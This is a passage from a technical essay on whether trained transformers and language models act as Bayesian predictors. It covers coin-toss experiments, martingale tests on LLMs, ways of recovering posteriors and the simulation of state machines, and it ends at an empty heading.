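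The model has three free parameters, α, β and γ, which were fitted to some of the trained networks and tested on others. Across 72 sets of conditions, with 11 training runs in each, it explained 97 percent of the variation in the regression networks' predictions on average and agreed with 92 percent of the classification outputs. This is a good fit for three parameters, though it covers only sequences from the training distribution. In three of the classification conditions, the estimated code size of the generalizing predictor was multiplied by five to obtain a good fit.

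The weights in this average depend on training and stay fixed while the network reads a sequence. For example, after 12 heads and 8 tails, a half-and-half blend of the two coin predictors gives heads a probability of 0.69. A Bayesian agent that began unsure whether its coin came from the two-coin set or the full range would give heads 0.63, because the sequence is about four times as likely under the full range. The difference disappears as the weights approach 0 or 1. In between, the model describes a network that is approximately Bayesian about its training data but does not update fully on the sequence it is reading.

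Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, the predictions moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor during training, but faster toward the memorizing predictor. They infer that the networks would eventually memorize, perhaps after very long training. They are extrapolating from networks trained on far fewer tasks than the thresholds Raventós and colleagues found, and for a fifth as many steps. In some of Wurgaft and colleagues' own runs, the drift leveled off before reaching the memorizing predictor, contrary to their theory. Lowering the learning rate during training reduced this discrepancy but did not reliably remove it, so the long-run behavior remains an open question.

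### Longer sequences

The networks of Genewein and colleagues lost accuracy relative to the exact algorithm on sequences longer than those in training. Researchers have now described precisely what replaces the Bayesian prediction for one task and one kind of transformer.

Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, studied a problem in which each sequence contains n hidden rates, all drawn from the same unknown distribution. For each rate, the network sees one random count whose average is that rate, and it has to estimate the rate. The other counts help because they give information about the unknown distribution. Each training sequence uses a new distribution drawn from a prior over distributions. The ideal estimate is the posterior mean under this two-level model, known as the hierarchical Bayes estimator.

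This estimator is usually hard to compute, so the exact comparison used priors over only 2, 5 or 10 distributions. The cases were chosen so that the estimator makes sizeable errors, because otherwise the network and the estimator might agree only because both were close to the truth. The network's distance from the estimator was small compared with the estimator's excess error, which supports a match at the training length.

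On longer sequences, the outputs followed a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood of the data to a power α below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. The best-fitting α was close to the training length divided by the test length. For example, a network trained on 20 coin tosses and tested on 40 would count each toss as half a toss. After 30 heads in 40 tosses, the ordinary posterior is Beta(31,11) and the half-weight posterior is Beta(16,6). Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 0.74 and 0.73, so comparing these predictions would barely reveal the difference, but the half-weight posterior is clearly wider. In effect, the network's confidence stops increasing beyond its training length.

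This is because these transformers have no information about position and their attention layers compute averages. Each output depends on the count in question and on the proportions of the different counts in the sequence, but not on the sequence's length. Duplicating the whole input leaves the estimates unchanged, while a Bayesian agent would become more certain. Without position information, the order of the inputs can't affect the estimates either, so the experiment doesn't show that training leads networks to ignore order. Language models do receive positions, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that the order of the examples in a prompt can change their predictions even where the Bayesian prediction ignores order.

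### Predictions fixed before the test

Feder and Urbanke make the most direct use of a prior fixed in advance. They wrote down the distribution of tasks, computed the exact Bayesian predictor from it, and derived what a trained transformer should do in new situations. They trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first network's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors, which measures the benefit of the narrower prior, was 2.290 bits.

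Their harder tasks have hidden structure. In one, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values, each value follows its own random process, and the code linking symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. The exact Bayesian predictor has to average over about 259 million possible codes. After 1,024 symbols, its expected loss was 0.0378 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor told the true process. This excess loss was about 0.040 for eight-layer transformers and 0.134 to 0.143 for two-layer transformers, whose results were near the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. A network that performs worse than the exact Bayesian predictor can therefore perform much like a Bayesian predictor with a simpler model of the task.

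The most telling test trained the network on 64 symbols linked to pairs by a fixed code, then scrambled the code without signaling the change. A Bayesian predictor that keeps using the old code can never recover, because no combination of two separate processes fits the scrambled data. Its predicted lasting excess loss was 2.237 bits per symbol in one condition. After 1,024 symbols, the measured excess loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for a two-layer transformer. A flexible predictor that treated the symbols as a single process would eventually have learned the scrambled version, but the transformer, like the Bayesian predictor, did not adapt.

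Feder and Urbanke also changed the random processes partway through a sequence. Replacing both processes should add twice as much loss as replacing one, or 0.345 bits, and they measured 0.350. They note that any predictor that handles the two processes separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so it is evidence of learned structure more than of Bayesian updating. The match in loss before and after the change is stronger evidence of Bayesian updating.

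Two other tests used inputs from the training distribution. In the first, the network had to predict what follows a symbol it was seeing for the first time. Networks trained on data with shared structure, where other symbols were informative, used those symbols and stayed within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Networks trained without that structure predicted almost uniformly. The second test examined when copying whatever followed a symbol earlier in the sequence improves prediction. After 64 symbols in one condition, using the order of the symbols improved prediction by 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer, each with an uncertainty of about 0.03 bits.

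These results compare losses. For the scrambled code and the changed processes, the test sequences come from outside the training prior, where equal loss no longer implies equal predictions. Two predictors could each lose 2.3 bits by making different mistakes. Matching losses at many points along the sequence make this less likely, but comparing the two sets of predictions after each history would show whether they are the same. The tests also cover only artificial sources with at most 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior.

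### Bayesian for some prior

Raventós and colleagues call the networks above their threshold non-Bayesian, while Wurgaft and colleagues call the same kind of behavior Bayes-optimal. They agree about the outputs but judge them against different priors. Ridge regression is Bayesian under a Gaussian prior over all weight vectors, but not under a prior over only the M weight vectors used in training.

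One objection to this flexibility is that any predictor counts as Bayesian if the prior can be chosen freely. This is true if the tasks can also be chosen freely. For any predictor π, one can define a single task that generates sequences with exactly the probabilities π assigns to them, and give that task all the prior probability. The posterior then never changes, and the posterior predictive distribution is π. This works for a predictor that always gives heads probability 0.7, and for one that predicts differently after heads-tails than after tails-heads.

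The claim that a network is Bayesian for some prior rules something out only if it restricts the tasks. If every task is a coin with a constant bias, a network that predicts differently after heads-tails than after tails-heads is not Bayesian for any prior, because the posterior doesn't depend on order. Bayesian predictors for such coins must also meet other conditions whatever the prior, including a martingale condition that Falck, Wang and Holmes found language models to violate. Many predictors still qualify, since the rule (n_H+a)/(n_H+n_T+a+b) is Bayesian for the prior Beta(a,b) for any positive a and b. Fitting a and b to a network's predictions may describe the network well, but it doesn't show that the network learned the prior it was trained on.

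In artificial tasks, the objection has a good answer. The experimenter wrote the program that draws the tasks, so the prior is set before the network exists, and the Bayesian predictor follows from it with nothing left to adjust. Its predictions can therefore fail, as those from the M-list prior did for the networks of Raventós and colleagues above the threshold, and those of the code-ignoring predictor did for the eight-layer networks of Feder and Urbanke.

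When a fixed set of tasks is drawn from a wider distribution, the experimenter knows both in advance but still has to choose which to test as the prior. There are only two candidates, but picking whichever one fits weakens the test. Wurgaft and colleagues only partly avoided this problem. They fixed both predictors in advance, fitted only the weights between them, and checked those weights on networks outside the fit. However, they chose the form of the complexity penalty, and adjusted it in three conditions, after seeing the results.

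This reply is mostly unavailable for language models, because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in web text. Feder and Urbanke add that no exact Bayesian predictor exists when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Researchers can still check a language model against conditions that hold for every prior over a stated family of tasks. Finding a particular prior that fits the model's outputs is much weaker evidence, because nobody can determine the correct prior independently of those outputs.

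## What predictions alone reveal about the posterior

The comparisons so far compute the Bayesian predictor from a known prior and check whether a network's outputs agree with it. One can also start from a network's predictions and ask which prior and posterior they imply. For coin tosses, the answer is surprisingly complete as long as the predictions don't depend on the order of the tosses.

### From predictions to a prior

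Multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities for the tosses in a sequence gives the probability it assigns to the whole sequence. The predictor is exchangeable if reordering a sequence never changes this probability. The counting rule is exchangeable. For example, it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12, and heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/12. Exchangeable tosses need not be independent, since under the counting rule an early head makes later heads more likely.

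The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable predictor of an endless sequence of tosses always has the form of a Bayesian agent with a prior over the coin's bias. Write μ for the prior. The probability of any particular sequence with n_H heads and n_T tails is then

∫ θ^(n_H) · (1−θ)^(n_T) dμ(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1

and exactly one μ satisfies this for all sequences. The theorem doesn't assume that the coin has a bias. In almost every endless sequence the share of heads settles at some value, and μ is the distribution of that value.

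Exchangeability guarantees that some prior over coin biases reproduces a sequence's probabilities only if the sequence is infinite. Suppose someone shuffles two cards, one marked heads and one marked tails, and deals both. Each order has probability 1/2, so the deal is exchangeable, but no prior over biases reproduces it. Two heads never occur, so the prior would have to put all its weight on a heads probability of 0, yet the first card is heads half the time.

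### Letting the predictor generate its own future

A single prediction is compatible with many posteriors. After one head, the counting rule gives the next head a probability of 2/3, but so does a predictor that is certain the bias is exactly 2/3. We can tell them apart by simulating future tosses from each. We draw the next toss from the predictor's current probabilities, add it to the history, compute a new prediction, and repeat.

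Starting from one head, the counting rule produces two more heads with probability 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2, two tails with probability 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6, and one of each with the remaining 1/3. More generally, the probability of k heads in the next N tosses is

2(k+1) / ((N+1)(N+2))

which rises in a straight line with k. As N grows, the share of heads k/N therefore has a density that approaches 2θ. This is the density of Beta(2,1), the posterior after one head. For example, the long-run share of heads exceeds one half in three quarters of the futures, and the posterior gives the same probability to a coin that favors heads. The futures of the certain predictor all settle at 2/3 instead, because its posterior is a single point.

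This procedure doesn't use the predictor's internal states. If we could get an exchangeable predictor's predictions after histories of any length, they would completely determine its posterior.

### What twenty tosses leave open

Real tests use sequences of limited length. The probability of k heads in a row is the average of θ^k under the prior, which statisticians call the prior's k-th moment. The probability of any other sequence is a combination of moments. For instance, the probability of heads then tails is the first moment minus the second, or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 under the uniform prior. Predictions for sequences of up to 20 tosses therefore determine the first 20 moments of the prior and nothing else about it.

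Two different priors over a coin's bias can give identical predictions for the first three tosses. Suppose one prior is uniform and the other puts equal probability on two biases, about 0.211 and 0.789 (1/2 ± 1/√12). Both priors have first three moments of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so they assign the same probability to every sequence of up to three tosses. Their predictions first differ on the fourth toss. After three heads, the probability of another head is 4/5 under the uniform prior and 7/9 under the two-coin prior.

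With 11 coins whose biases and weights come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, the agreement extends to every sequence of up to 21 tosses. This prior excludes every bias between 0.37 and 0.49, a range with probability 0.12 under the uniform prior. No test limited to 20 tosses could distinguish the two priors, even if it covered every possible sequence. The ambiguity is mostly about fine detail, since any prior that fits must have the same mean and variance as the uniform one. Still, a network can match the counting rule perfectly up to its training length without having a uniform prior.

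### The martingale property

A trained network may not be exchangeable at all, and checking every reordering of every sequence is impossible. One consequence of exchangeability is easier to test. Under an agent's own probabilities, the average of its next prediction must equal its present one. This is the martingale property. After one head, the counting rule's prediction of 2/3 will become 3/4 if another head follows and 1/2 if a tail does. The average is

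2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 2/3

The average on the left is also the agent's current probability that the toss after next lands heads. For an exchangeable predictor, swapping the next two tosses doesn't change their joint probability, so this probability must equal the one for the very next toss. This holds after any history and for any prior.

Suppose a predictor follows the counting rule except that it jumps to 0.9 after two heads. After one head, its predictions imply that heads has probability 2/3 on the next toss and 2/3 · 0.9 + 1/3 · 1/2, or about 0.77, on the toss after that, although it has no evidence that distinguishes the two tosses. No prior over a constant bias produces this mismatch, so an experimenter who finds it can rule out all such priors without guessing which one the network might have.

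Passing the martingale test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a predictor can satisfy the martingale property without being exchangeable. For example, one rule starts with a 1/2 probability of heads, then moves a third of the way toward 1 after each head and a third of the way toward 0 after each tail. Its expected next prediction, under its own current probabilities, always equals its current one. But it gives recent tosses more weight, so it predicts heads with probability 4/9 after heads-tails and 5/9 after tails-heads. An exchangeable predictor would give the same probability after both sequences.

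### Tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this idea to six language models released between 2020 and 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of GPT-3, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Each prompt described the data as independent draws from one source and listed up to 100 of them. The model then continued the list, usually 200 times. The data were tosses of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean, and records of invented patients with or without a fever and a disease.

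One test compared the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half, which should agree apart from chance. Another checked whether the change from the next value to a later one was related to the value just before them. For both, Falck and colleagues simulated a Bayesian model with a very broad prior and checked whether the language model's result fell within the range covering 95 percent of the simulations. Using a very different prior in one coin setting hardly changed the range.

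With 50 observed tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian agent, GPT-4 being the main exception. With continuations of 100 tosses, more of them fell outside it. When Llama 2 and Mistral extended 100 tosses by 1,000 more, their continuations drifted steadily toward one side of the coin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed the martingale tests on the patient records. On bell-curve data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed. But the numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of only 0.71, although the prompt gave the variance of the source as 1. A Bayesian agent's predictions must have a variance of at least 1 because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise, so GPT-3.5 did not behave like a Bayesian agent for this source even though it passed the martingale tests.

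Another test measured the spread of the biases estimated from different continuations, which approximates the width of the posterior. For a Bayesian agent, this spread shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n observations. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right if the hypothesis is that these models behave like Bayesian agents whenever the data are exchangeable. The coin results are less decisive about whether a model approximates a Bayesian agent over short sequences because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance at each step of no longer treating the list as coin tosses, the chance that it lapses somewhere in 100 steps is 63 percent. There is also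 a Bayesian reason to expect failures, since lists in ordinary text often have patterns or change partway through. The predictions of an agent with a sensible prior over such text would not be exchangeable, even if a prompt described the data as independent. The tests therefore rule out a Bayesian agent for coins of constant bias, which leaves open whether the models act as Bayesian agents for text.

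Later work partly defends the Bayesian description. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also used biased coins, and attributes poor performance more to bad priors than to bad updating. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concedes that exact exchangeability fails because transformers use positional information, but argues that a model's total log loss can stay close to that of a Bayesian reference. This weaker form of equivalence would not justify inferring a posterior from the model's continuations, where small drifts add up.

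Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to multiple-choice questions. Two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answered the same question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers. In the paper's illustrative case, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the failure is mostly temporary, though they note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

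The distribution a model settles on can also be less accurate than its answers when asked only once. On one benchmark of common-sense questions, Llama's settled distribution gave the right answer 50 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when Kim and colleagues asked each question once. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently restored accuracy to 78 percent. The added instruction to keep answering may have caused some of the loss, but the drop is still a reason not to treat the settled distribution as what the model "really" believed at the start.

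### Recovering the posteriors of trained transformers

If a transformer was trained on a known prior, researchers can compare the recovered posterior with the exact one. Aswadi and colleagues sampled future observations from such networks, a method called predictive Monte Carlo. Their first network was a small two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 511 tosses from coins with uniformly distributed biases. They gave it 32 tosses, let it generate 450 more, recorded the share of heads in all 482, and repeated this 1,000 times.

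After 5 heads and 27 tails, the histogram of shares of heads closely followed Beta(6,28). With no tosses in the prompt, it followed the uniform prior. Aswadi and colleagues plotted the same comparison for nine prompts, from coins with biases of 0.1 to 0.9. Stopping after 450 tosses makes little difference. For the prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, an exact Bayesian predictor would give shares with a standard deviation of about 0.062, compared with 0.064 for the true posterior.

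They argue that comparing predictions can miss differences between posteriors. Their example is a regression problem with two unknown weights. After a single example, a Gaussian prior and a prior that favors weights near zero lead to posteriors with the same mean but different shapes. For a suitable new input, both posteriors give the same average prediction, but the distribution of predictions has one peak under one posterior and two under the other.

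They then looked for the shift from memorizing to generalizing that comes with more training tasks. They used urns with balls of 12 colors, linear regressions with eight weights, and Markov chains over ten symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Order matters in a Markov chain, but only through the first symbol and the number of times each transition between symbols occurs. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for this case, so the long-run frequencies of these transitions play the role of the coin's bias.

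With few training tasks (eight urns or regressions, or four Markov chains), the recovered prior matched the training tasks. After prompts from those tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing one, though less closely for the Markov chains, which have 90 free parameters. With more tasks, the recovered posterior moved toward the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, it approached the generalizing posterior early in training and the memorizing one later. Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues found similar shifts in predictions.

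The two kinds of measurement did not always agree. For the urns, the shift from memorizing to generalizing appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the predictions over prompts of 16 symbols, probably because the recovered posterior also depends on 239 later predictions. Under the martingale property, the mean of the recovered posterior must equal the network's prediction immediately after the prompt, so comparing the two would test for drift over the later predictions with little computation.

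The hardest result to interpret comes from the regression network trained on eight tasks. After a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. Either the network departs from both on unfamiliar prompts, or its predictions violate the conditions the method needs to recover a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which, and they did not verify the conditions for any of their networks. When the recovered posterior matches a known one, the match is good evidence that the method worked, but in those cases the experimenter already knew what to look for. The method would be most useful for a network whose posterior nobody can compute, and there its output still needs independent support.

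Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, weaken the conditions and dispense with generated futures. They estimate the width of the posterior from how far each observation moves the predictions. If g_k is the probability of heads after k tosses, the posterior after n tosses is approximately a bell curve with mean g_n and variance

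(1/n²) · Σ k² · (g_k − g_(k−1))², summed over k from 1 to n

Under the counting rule, the k-th toss changes the prediction by the difference between the toss (1 or 0) and the previous prediction, divided by k+2. Multiplying each change by k roughly cancels the division, so the squared products average about θ(1−θ), the variance of one toss. Dividing this average by n gives approximately the variance of the posterior. A predictor that is certain of the bias never changes its prediction, and the formula correctly gives it a variance of zero.

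For a coin-trained transformer, the bell curve closely matched the exact posterior after 200 tosses. Fortini and colleagues also checked their conditions on two such transformers, one trained for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. The results were consistent with a weak condition that lets upward and downward drifts cancel, but neither network met a stricter one that limits the drift's size in either direction. The less-trained network drifted more. Fortini and colleagues did not test the weak condition on TabPFN, and other researchers had already found that TabPFN violates the martingale property.

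### A posterior as a summary of dispositions

Aswadi and colleagues' method overcomes the limits of comparing single predictions or averages, though they present it as overcoming the limits of comparing predictions in general. The network generates each future using only its next-toss predictions after longer and longer histories. Two networks that give the same predictions after every history therefore generate futures with the same probabilities, and the method assigns them the same posterior. If it were possible to build a lookup table with an entry for every history of up to 482 tosses, it would pass as easily as the counting machine.

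The recovered posterior summarizes what the network would predict after each possible continuation of the tosses. It distinguishes an agent that gives 2/3 because it has seen one head from an agent that is certain of 2/3, and it shows how much evidence each would need to change its forecast. If beliefs are dispositions, this may be all that having a posterior requires.

Recovering the posterior from a network's predictions doesn't show whether any state inside the network encodes it. A recurrent network's memory state must determine the recovered posterior, but an observer may have to run the network forward many times, for hundreds of steps each, to find out what it is. A network that stores two counts and one that stores every toss would both yield Beta(2,1) after one head, and an observer could tell them apart only by comparing their states.

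## Simulation between state machines

The states of two machines are hard to compare when they are different kinds of object, such as a pair of counts and a list of 64 numbers. To compare them, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the notion of simulation from the study of state-transition systems, where researchers also develop ways to check that a rewritten program still behaves like the original.

### The definition and its direction

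Take two state machines, N and M, that read the same inputs. Both are deterministic, so the current state and the input fix the next state and the output. M simulates N, written N ≤ M, if some function φ assigns a state of M to every state of N and meets two conditions:

- Transitions: if input x takes N from state s to state s′, then x takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- Outputs: N in state s and M in state φ(s) give the same output on every input x.

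Mikulik and colleagues state the first condition for whole traces, the sequences of states that a machine passes through as it reads its inputs, but checking the condition at each step gives the same result. They call M and N computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

The direction of simulation is easy to confuse because the function maps the simulated machine's states to the simulator's. If M simulates N, then N's state determines M's. "The Bayesian agent simulates the network" therefore means that the network's memory determines the Bayesian agent's state at every step, and "the network simulates the Bayesian agent" means that the Bayesian agent's state determines the network's memory. Unlike in ordinary speech, a small machine often simulates a much larger one under this definition, because the larger machine's state contains everything needed to work out the smaller one's.

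The function must also send N's start state to M's start state. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) includes this requirement in its definition of the same notion, which it calls a functional simulation. Mikulik and colleagues leave it implicit, but it follows from their assumption that each machine has a fixed initial state and that a sequence of inputs produces a single trace. Without this requirement, a coin predictor with a uniform prior would simulate one with the prior Beta(2,1), although their first predictions for heads are 1/2 and 2/3. The function would add one to the count of heads in each state of the Beta(2,1) predictor, which gives a state of the uniform-prior predictor with the same predictions from then on.

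In the machines of Mikulik and colleagues, the output depends on the latest input and the previous state. For a coin predictor, these determine the new state, so we can equally well assign each prediction to that state.

### Three coin predictors

Three machines can follow the counting rule exactly and still differ in their states.

The recorder stores the whole sequence of tosses and counts the heads and tails each time it predicts. It can reach 2,097,151 states over 0 to 20 tosses, one for each possible sequence. The counter stores only the pair (n_H, n_T) and can reach 231 states over the same range. The relabeled counter stores the number of tosses n and the difference d = n_H − n_T, and gives heads a probability of (n+d+2)/(2n+4). After one head, n and d are both 1 and the prediction is 4/6, the same as the counter's 2/3.

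The counter simulates the recorder. The function φ sends each sequence to its counts, so heads-tails goes to (1,1) and heads-tails-heads goes to (2,1). Another head adds one toss to the stored sequence and one to the count of heads, so φ still gives the right counts. The predictions also agree, because the recorder computes them from the same counts. φ can send many recorder states to the same counts. For example, it sends 184,756 of them to (10,10).

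The recorder does not simulate the counter. A simulation in this direction would need a function from counts to sequences. The start state (0,0) would go to the empty sequence, (1,0) to heads, and (0,1) to tails. Tails takes the counter from (1,0) to (1,1), so (1,1) would have to go to heads-tails. But heads takes the counter from (0,1) to (1,1), so (1,1) would also have to go to tails-heads. A function gives only one value for each input, so no such function exists. Mikulik and colleagues call this a failure of injectivity, meaning that φ sends different states to the same state and so has no inverse.

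The counter and the relabeled counter simulate each other, because we can compute n and d from the counts and the counts from n and d.

| Simulated machine (N) | Simulator (M) | Function from N's states to M's | Does M simulate N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Counter | Count the heads and tails | Yes |
| Counter | Recorder | None, since (1,1) would need two values | No |
| Counter | Relabeled counter | Add and subtract the counts | Yes |
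| Relabeled counter | Counter | n_H = (n+d)/2, n_T = (n−d)/2 | Yes |

### Which histories need different states

Two distinct states can give the same prediction. The counter gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both (0,0) and (1,1), but after observing a head it must predict 2/3 from the first state and 3/5 from the second.

Vaandrager and colleagues call two states apart if some sequence of further inputs leads to different outputs from them, and they call such a sequence a witness. A single head is a witness for (0,0) and (1,1). One toss is enough to separate any two states of the counter. If p is the current prediction and p′ the prediction after a head, then p′ − p = (1 − p)/(n + 3), so p and p′ determine n, and n and p determine the number of heads.

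Apartness concerns only outputs, so an experimenter can establish it without looking inside the machine. Vaandrager and colleagues use it to learn an unknown machine from its responses. Their algorithm keeps an observation tree, which has a separate state for every input sequence tried so far and is therefore a recorder. A functional simulation always exists from this tree to the hidden machine, but which of the tree's states the simulation merges is unknown. It cannot merge states that are apart. The algorithm gradually collects states that are all apart from one another, proposes a machine built from them, and has a teacher check it. For k possible inputs, n states and counterexamples of length up to m, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to kn² + n log m.

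Apartness gives a lower limit on the number of states in a machine but no upper limit, since the recorder and the counter pass the same tests. Input-output tests can therefore show that a network is in different states after two histories, but never that it is in the same state.

This way of grouping histories dates from 1957, when John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem named after them, which concerns machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Two strings belong to the same group if no continuation leads to acceptance for one and rejection for the other. A finite machine can accept exactly the right strings if and only if there are finitely many groups, and the smallest such machine has one state for each group. For a coin predictor, the outputs are probabilities, and two histories belong together if the predictions agree after every continuation. Each group corresponds to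 one value of the minimal sufficient statistic. A machine is minimal if it can reach all its states and any two of them give different outputs after some continuation. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) defines a minimal machine as one for which no equivalent machine has fewer states, which is the same condition for finite machines.

The minimal machine depends on the prior. Suppose half of the coins have a bias of 0.2 and half a bias of 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of a 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. After one head and one tail, every later prediction is the same as if no toss had happened. The minimal machine can reach only 41 states within 20 tosses, one for each surplus from −20 to 20. A machine that kept both counts would make the same predictions but would not be minimal.

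### Equal behavior implies one-way simulation

A function from the recorder's states to the counter's was easy to find in the coin example, which is an instance of a general result. Suppose N and M are deterministic machines that can reach all their states, they give the same outputs on every input sequence, and M is minimal. Then M simulates N.

To prove this, take any state s of N. Some input sequence u leads N from its start state to s. Run M on u and let φ(s) be the state M reaches.

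We have to check that φ(s) does not depend on which sequence we chose. Suppose u and v both lead N to s. Then N gives the same outputs after u as after v, whatever inputs follow. M agrees with N on every sequence, so the same is true of M. The two states that M reaches are therefore not apart, and since M is minimal, they are the same state.

Suppose the sequence u leads N to s, and input x takes N from s to s′. Then u followed by x leads N to s′, so φ(s′) is by definition the state that M reaches on u followed by x. This is the state that x leads to from φ(s), so φ preserves transitions. It also preserves outputs, because N and M agree on every sequence, and it maps N's start state to M's, because the empty sequence leaves both machines in their start states. No other function meets these conditions, because the start state and the transitions determine every value of φ.

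*Automata Learning* (Urbat and Schröder, 2019) defines an automaton as minimal if it can reach all its states and every other such automaton with the same behavior has exactly one structure-preserving function into it. Urbat and Schröder prove that every behavior has a minimal automaton, which is unique up to relabeling. Their framework allows infinitely many states, and outputs other than acceptance and rejection, so it covers a coin predictor that never stops counting.

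Conversely, if M simulates N, the two machines give the same outputs on every sequence, because each step of N matches a step of M with the same output. *Kleene Algebra* (2025), a text on the algebra of such machines, proves this for automata. When M is minimal, M therefore simulates N exactly when the two machines behave identically.

Showing that the minimal Bayesian predictor exactly simulates a network therefore adds nothing to showing that the two are fully behaviorally equivalent. If a network makes the counting rule's predictions after every sequence, then the counter simulates it, even if the network only records the sequence and does no counting until it predicts. Mikulik and colleagues found that their Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, while the networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agents less accurately. Closely matching predictions should already lead us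 to expect the first result.

### Two-way simulation and relabeling

Simulation in both directions is a much stronger condition. Suppose φ maps N's states to M's and ψ maps M's states back to N's. Applying φ and then ψ maps N's start state to itself. Both functions preserve transitions, so if this round trip maps a state s to itself, it does the same for every state N can reach from s with one input. N can reach all its states from the start, so the round trip maps every state to itself, and the same argument applies to M. The two functions are therefore inverses, and the machines differ only in the names of their states.

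This argument doesn't require either machine to be minimal. Two recorders, one storing heads as 1 and the other as 0, simulate each other just as the two counters do. But if M is the minimal Bayesian machine, two-way simulation implies that the network is minimal too, so the network distinguishes two histories only if some continuation requires different predictions after them.

Two machines can simulate each other even if they compute their next states differently. Suppose we number the counter's 231 states in random order and store the transitions in a table with 420 entries, two for each of the 210 states that the counter can reach before the twentieth toss. The resulting machine is computationally equivalent to the counter over 20 tosses, but it looks up each next state instead of adding one to a count. Computational equivalence depends on which histories share a state and how the states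 connect, not on whether the machine updates its state by arithmetic or lookup. That difference matters when the tosses go beyond the end of the table.

### Bisimulation and the role of determinism

Another standard way to compare machines step by step in computer science is to find a bisimulation, a relation that pairs states of one machine with states of another. Paired states must give the same output, and each input must lead from a pair to another pair. Unlike a function, a relation can pair one state with many. We can pair every sequence with its counts, so the counter's state (1,1) is paired with both heads-tails and tails-heads. The recorder and the counter are therefore bisimilar, although the recorder doesn't simulate the counter.

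*Kleene Algebra* proves that two states of deterministic automata are bisimilar exactly when they have the same behavior. For finite machines, it also describes a check that starts with the pair of start states and repeatedly adds the pairs that each input leads to. The check stops with a negative answer if it finds a pair whose outputs differ, and the machines are bisimilar if it runs out of new pairs first. *The SL synchronous language, revisited* proves a similar result for a programming language and calls it "an expected property of deterministic systems".

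Nondeterministic machines can produce the same sequences without being bisimilar. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. Another unpredictably selects which single drink it will offer as it takes the coin. Both machines can produce the sequences coin-tea and coin-coffee and no others, but they are not bisimilar because the choice happens at different stages. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) explains that bisimulation exists to capture this kind of difference.

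Meta-learned agents with fixed weights are deterministic state machines, even if they choose actions at random, because their inputs fully determine their states. A bandit agent, for example, outputs a probability for each arm, then receives the randomly drawn arm and its reward as its next input. Testing such agents for bisimilarity therefore adds nothing to comparing their outputs, and simulation by the network is the only exact comparison that goes further.

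### Limits of a twenty-toss test

The results so far assume that two machines agree on every input sequence. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) also defines equivalence over a stated set of inputs. If that set contains only the sequences of at most 20 tosses, the counter is no longer the smallest equivalent machine.

After the twentieth toss, a machine needs only the right current prediction, because the test includes no later ones. The states (10,10) and (0,0) both predict 1/2, so a designer can delete (10,10) and send the machine to (0,0) instead. Likewise, (0,9) can replace (1,19) because both predict 1/11. The designer can remove 11 of the 231 states this way, and a machine needs at least 220 states to match the counting rule over 20 tosses.

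The smallest machine is also no longer unique. Any of the ten states from (0,0) to (9,9) can replace (10,10), which gives ten machines that agree throughout the test and disagree as soon as it ends. If (0,0) is the replacement, the machine gives heads a probability of 2/3 after ten heads, ten tails and another head, whereas the counting rule gives 12/23, about 0.52. Nobody expects a trained network to do this, but it shows that the theorem's minimal machine is unique only if agreement extends beyond the length of any test.

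### Machines that almost agree

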